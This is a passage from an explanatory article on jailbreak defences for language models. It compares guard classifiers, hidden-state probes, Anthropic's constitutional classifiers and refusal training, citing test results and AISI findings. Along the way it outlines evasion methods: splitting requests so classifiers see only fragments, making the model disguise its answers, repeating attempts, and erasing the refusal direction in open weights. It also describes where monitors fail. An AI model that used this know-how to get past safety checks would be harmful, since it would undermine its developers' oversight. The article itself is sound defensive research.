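| Perplexity filter | Prompt | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Prompt | 71% | 59% | 96% |
| GPT-OSS-safeguard | Prompt | 17% | 30% | 64% |
| WildGuard | Prompt | 3% | 26% | 72% |
| WildGuard | Prompt and answer | 20% | 60% | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Prompt and answer | 17% | 97% | 41% |

WildGuard gives the clearest comparison because it was tested both with and without access to the model's answer. With the answer available, it did much better against ReNeLLM, as expected, but much worse against SequentialBreak. Llama Guard stopped almost none of SequentialBreak's attacks, perhaps because the harmful material was only part of a longer answer.

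Repeated attempts also get more requests past a guard model. With Llama Guard in place, one run through ReNeLLM's 20 variations succeeded on about 15% of requests, and four runs succeeded on 41%.

### Combining guards

Since input and output guards miss different attacks, using both should help. Luo and Han recommend three combinations, depending on whether an organisation cares most about security, answer quality or memory. They chose these combinations using older models, then tested them on two newer ones with HarmBench's 200 standard requests. The table's last two columns give results for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. ReNeLLM succeeded 92% of the time when that model had no defence. The harmless prompts are 250 questions from XSTest that resemble unsafe ones, and the undefended model refused none of them.

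| Priority | Defences | Guards' total parameters | Added time per answer | ReNeLLM success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Two input guards, a safety reminder, three output guards | 43.1 billion | 2.16 seconds | 0% | 8.0% |
| Answer quality | Two input guards, two output guards | 35.1 billion | 0.48 seconds | 6% | 7.2% |
| Memory | Two small input guards | 7.1 billion | None | 57% | 1.2% |

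The cheapest combination, which reads only prompts, stopped fewer than half of ReNeLLM's attacks on this model. The paper still reports an average reduction in attack success of 84.8% for it, because it stopped nearly all the other attacks. Averaging percentage reductions can also give small changes too much weight. On GPT-5.4-mini, the second combination reduced DSN's success rate from 2% to 0.5%, a difference of three requests, which counted as a 75% reduction.

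A second layer of guards helps only if it catches attacks that the first one missed. On Vicuna, ReNeLLM succeeded on 48% of requests with two input guards, 11% with two output guards, and 4% with all four. That is about what we would expect if the two layers made unrelated mistakes. For SequentialBreak, the figures were 19%, 56% and 20%. If the mistakes had been unrelated, all four guards together would have cut its success rate to about 11%, but adding the output guards did not improve on the input guards alone.

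Defences can also interfere with each other. When the researchers added a safety reminder to a combination of two input guards and three output guards, SequentialBreak's success rate on Vicuna fell from 19% to 5%, but ReNeLLM's rose from 1% to 5%. The test used 100 requests, so ReNeLLM's rise could be due to chance. Luo and Han acknowledge that rewriting a prompt may affect how well a later guard works.

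Neither Luo and Han nor Pratap and colleagues tailored their attacks to the defences. Luo and Han selected theirs for their success on undefended models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attacks adapted to published defences can bypass them.

### SafeDecoding and hidden-state monitors

SafeDecoding compares a model with a copy that has had extra training in refusing, and makes the tokens the copy prefers more likely in the first few tokens of the reply. It can work on prompts that look normal, but only if the copy treats the request as one to refuse, and rewording can prevent that. An attacker might also get the model to begin with a harmless task, so that the dangerous part comes after the tokens SafeDecoding affects. In the tests on AGILE, SafeDecoding worked much better on one model than on the other.

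A hidden-state monitor uses calculations that the model has already made. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe one that Anthropic developed for its Claude models. It is a linear probe, which turns the hidden states at each token into an estimated probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is a list of the hidden states from every layer, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1.

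The probe has to raise an alarm while the model is still writing, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two replies begin with the same description of types of paper, and only one goes on to give forbidden folding instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared opening, even though it is harmless.

To avoid this, the researchers average the probe's score over 16 tokens and give each position in the text a weight:

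weight ∝ exp(average score)

A low score means the probe classifies the text as harmless. The opening then gets little weight in training, so the probe can label it harmless with little penalty. A high score in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, which trains the probe to avoid false alarms.

Rewording should be more likely to defeat a probe that reads only the prompt than one that also reads the reply. PAIR's rewritten prompts suppressed the harmfulness signal in Chua and colleagues' tests, so a monitor like JBShield, which reads only the prompt's hidden states, might miss a good rewording. Anthropic's probe also reads the reply, and an answer useful to the attacker has to express the harmful content in some form.

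Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time, only slightly more often than with a separate guard based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the probe and the guard worked better than using either alone, and their scores were less correlated than those of two guards.

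The probe takes far less computation than a separate guard model. On a 27-billion-parameter model, it needs an estimated 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate four-billion-parameter guard. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the guards did. The test also used a fixed collection of old attacks, so it doesn't show how well the probe would work against someone trying to evade it.

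### Anthropic's deployed classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first version of this system, which used separate input and output classifiers. The researchers trained both on synthetic examples generated from written rules about forbidden and permitted content. The output classifier checked the reply as the model wrote it. The system increased compute by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

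Further testing revealed two weaknesses. Some attacks spread the request across a longer text so that the input classifier detected only harmless fragments. Others made the model disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that it couldn't be understood without the prompt. These attacks also made the model less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another.

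Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the prompt. This improved protection but took more compute, so they then ran a lighter check on all traffic and sent only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In the final version, the probe does the first check and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system combines their scores.

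For each version, they paid outside testers to look for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. They called a jailbreak high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Costs in the table are relative to their own version of the older design.

| System | Relative cost | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Real traffic refused |
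|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the strongest result. The final system refused about 0.05% of requests (one in 2,000), compared with the original 0.38%, but most of that drop had already been achieved by the researchers' newer version of the old design. The 0.05% covers all traffic, most of which presumably has nothing to do with weapons, so biologists and chemists may be refused more often.

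The evidence for better protection is weaker. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk jailbreaks, so finding only one could be luck. The designs also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and payments during testing. But all three newer systems had lower rates than the old one, which makes a real improvement more likely.

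In more than 1,700 hours of work, no tester found a jailbreak that made the final system answer all eight questions in enough detail. The same was true of the version with two classifiers until experts outside the payment scheme found such jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, against the best-defended systems.

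### Training refusals to hold across contexts

Safety training that covers more of the contexts and forms a request can take should make rewording less effective. But it is hard to make this training generalise, since the model that Ding and colleagues trained against one ReNeLLM scenario remained vulnerable to a less similar one. A convincing test therefore needs attacks that the developer didn't train against.

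OpenAI included such attacks in its tests of GPT-6 Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker model that had produced none of the training data. Astra refused a high share of the prompts. It was also better than earlier models at resisting unfamiliar attackers that adapted over several turns. The tests left out the classifiers that protect the public service, so they measured the model's own refusals.

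OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This gap may exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI says it designed the prompts in its fixed tests to defeat earlier models, and if it chose the cybersecurity prompts the same way, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been at a disadvantage. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests, so the gain doesn't seem to come from refusing everything suspicious.

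Open models give a more mixed picture. In October 2026, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight of them without added guards. They sent each model 264 harmful requests, both plainly and as jailbreaks, and used the same automatic judge for all the answers. Their main measure is:

resilience gap = (safe responses without an attack) − (safe responses under attack)

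Attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65%. The increase was largest for violent crime, from 1.56% to 16.67%, and for indiscriminate weapons, from 3.65% to 17.85%. Models refused plain requests in these categories most reliably, so attacks had more refusals to overcome. Attacks based on role-play or templates produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and those that wrapped the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encodings, direct attempts to override the rules and small changes to the text all stayed below 15%.

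The three smaller systems, with up to 31 billion parameters by the benchmark's count, lost about 21 points on average. The averages imply that the five larger ones, taken together, hardly changed. Three of those five, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. The researchers suggest several possible reasons:

- The model may not have understood the altered request.
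- The judge may have failed to decode a disguised answer.
- The model may have recognised the jailbreak and refused it.

A model that recognises only a jailbreak's form may also refuse harmless requests written that way, as Claude v1.3 did with role-play. Sending it harmless requests in the same form would help show whether it recognises harm or only the form.

The comparison by size is tentative. One of the three smaller models, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also used in creating one of the attacks and choosing the settings for others, which may have exaggerated its loss.

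The judge's errors are a bigger problem. When Maple and colleagues compared it with human labels, it labelled 16.4% of unsafe responses safe and 37.9% of safe responses unsafe. These error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have reported at least 37.9% of all responses as unsafe, about twice the 18.65% it reported under attack. The human-labelled responses must have been harder to judge than most. Without separate error rates for plain and attacked requests, we can't tell how much of the 7.57-point gap comes from the judge.

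### What outside testers have found

Testers of commercial systems often measure how long an expert takes to find a working attack. For a well-defended system, this is a better measure than the success rate of a fixed set of prompts, because one universal jailbreak can be used many times.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says the institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. It compares two leading systems released six months apart. For biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on the first system, but more than seven hours and a new attack on the second. Both attacks got the models to comply at similar rates, so the improvement was in the skill and time an attack required.

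Protection varied greatly by subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) said jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies may deploy a classifier for only one kind of harm, and subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to block without refusing ordinary users.

More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In AISI's data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. A stronger model can even be easier to attack if it can interpret a language or code that its monitoring model can't.

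Strong protection in biology is therefore weak evidence of protection in other subjects. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent.

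When Anthropic's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The user may still get an answer, so a judge that only checks for refusals could count this as a successful jailbreak even though the safeguard worked as intended.

People also disagree about what counts as breaking such a system. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its release, and that Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak. Anthropic later published a list of the harms its cybersecurity classifiers are and aren't meant to prevent, along with a draft scale for rating jailbreak severity.

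Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-level jailbreak for Fable 5.1. In the same system card, it reports that the related model Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Both can be true because a model can become slightly worse at refusing ordinary harmful requests while its classifiers still block the most dangerous ones.

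### Why results on small open models don't carry over

Most experiments on combining scenarios with rephrasing use a small open model with no guards. A high success rate there means the prompt got past the model's trained refusals. On a protected commercial service, the same prompt might also have to pass an input check, a hidden-state monitor and an output check. The provider can also watch for suspicious accounts. OpenAI, for example, makes its models refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers risky.

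Repeated attempts are therefore riskier on a commercial service, and a successful attack may stop working once the provider finds it. The attacker also can't see the classifiers' scores, which makes it harder to adjust a prompt to get past them.

A layered system may be unsafe even if published attacks fail on it. Those attacks weren't built for it, and AISI's experts succeeded by developing new ones. We also can't estimate the whole system's failure rate by multiplying the layers' separate rates, since SequentialBreak shows that a second layer may add no protection.

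Downloadable models lack most of these layers because the developer no longer controls how they run. A company that hosts an open model can add guards and monitor its users, but someone who runs the model privately can leave out both. Trained refusals come with the weights, but AISI notes that users can remove them cheaply. One way is to erase the refusal direction. The developer can't withdraw the copies people already have or force their owners to install a fix. According to Davies, open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed systems.

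Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model is one protection that could still work after someone downloads it. AISI describes early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can stop a model from learning harmful skills while preserving useful ones. Rewording a request wouldn't help an attacker if the model didn't know the answer, but it's still unclear how precise this removal can be.
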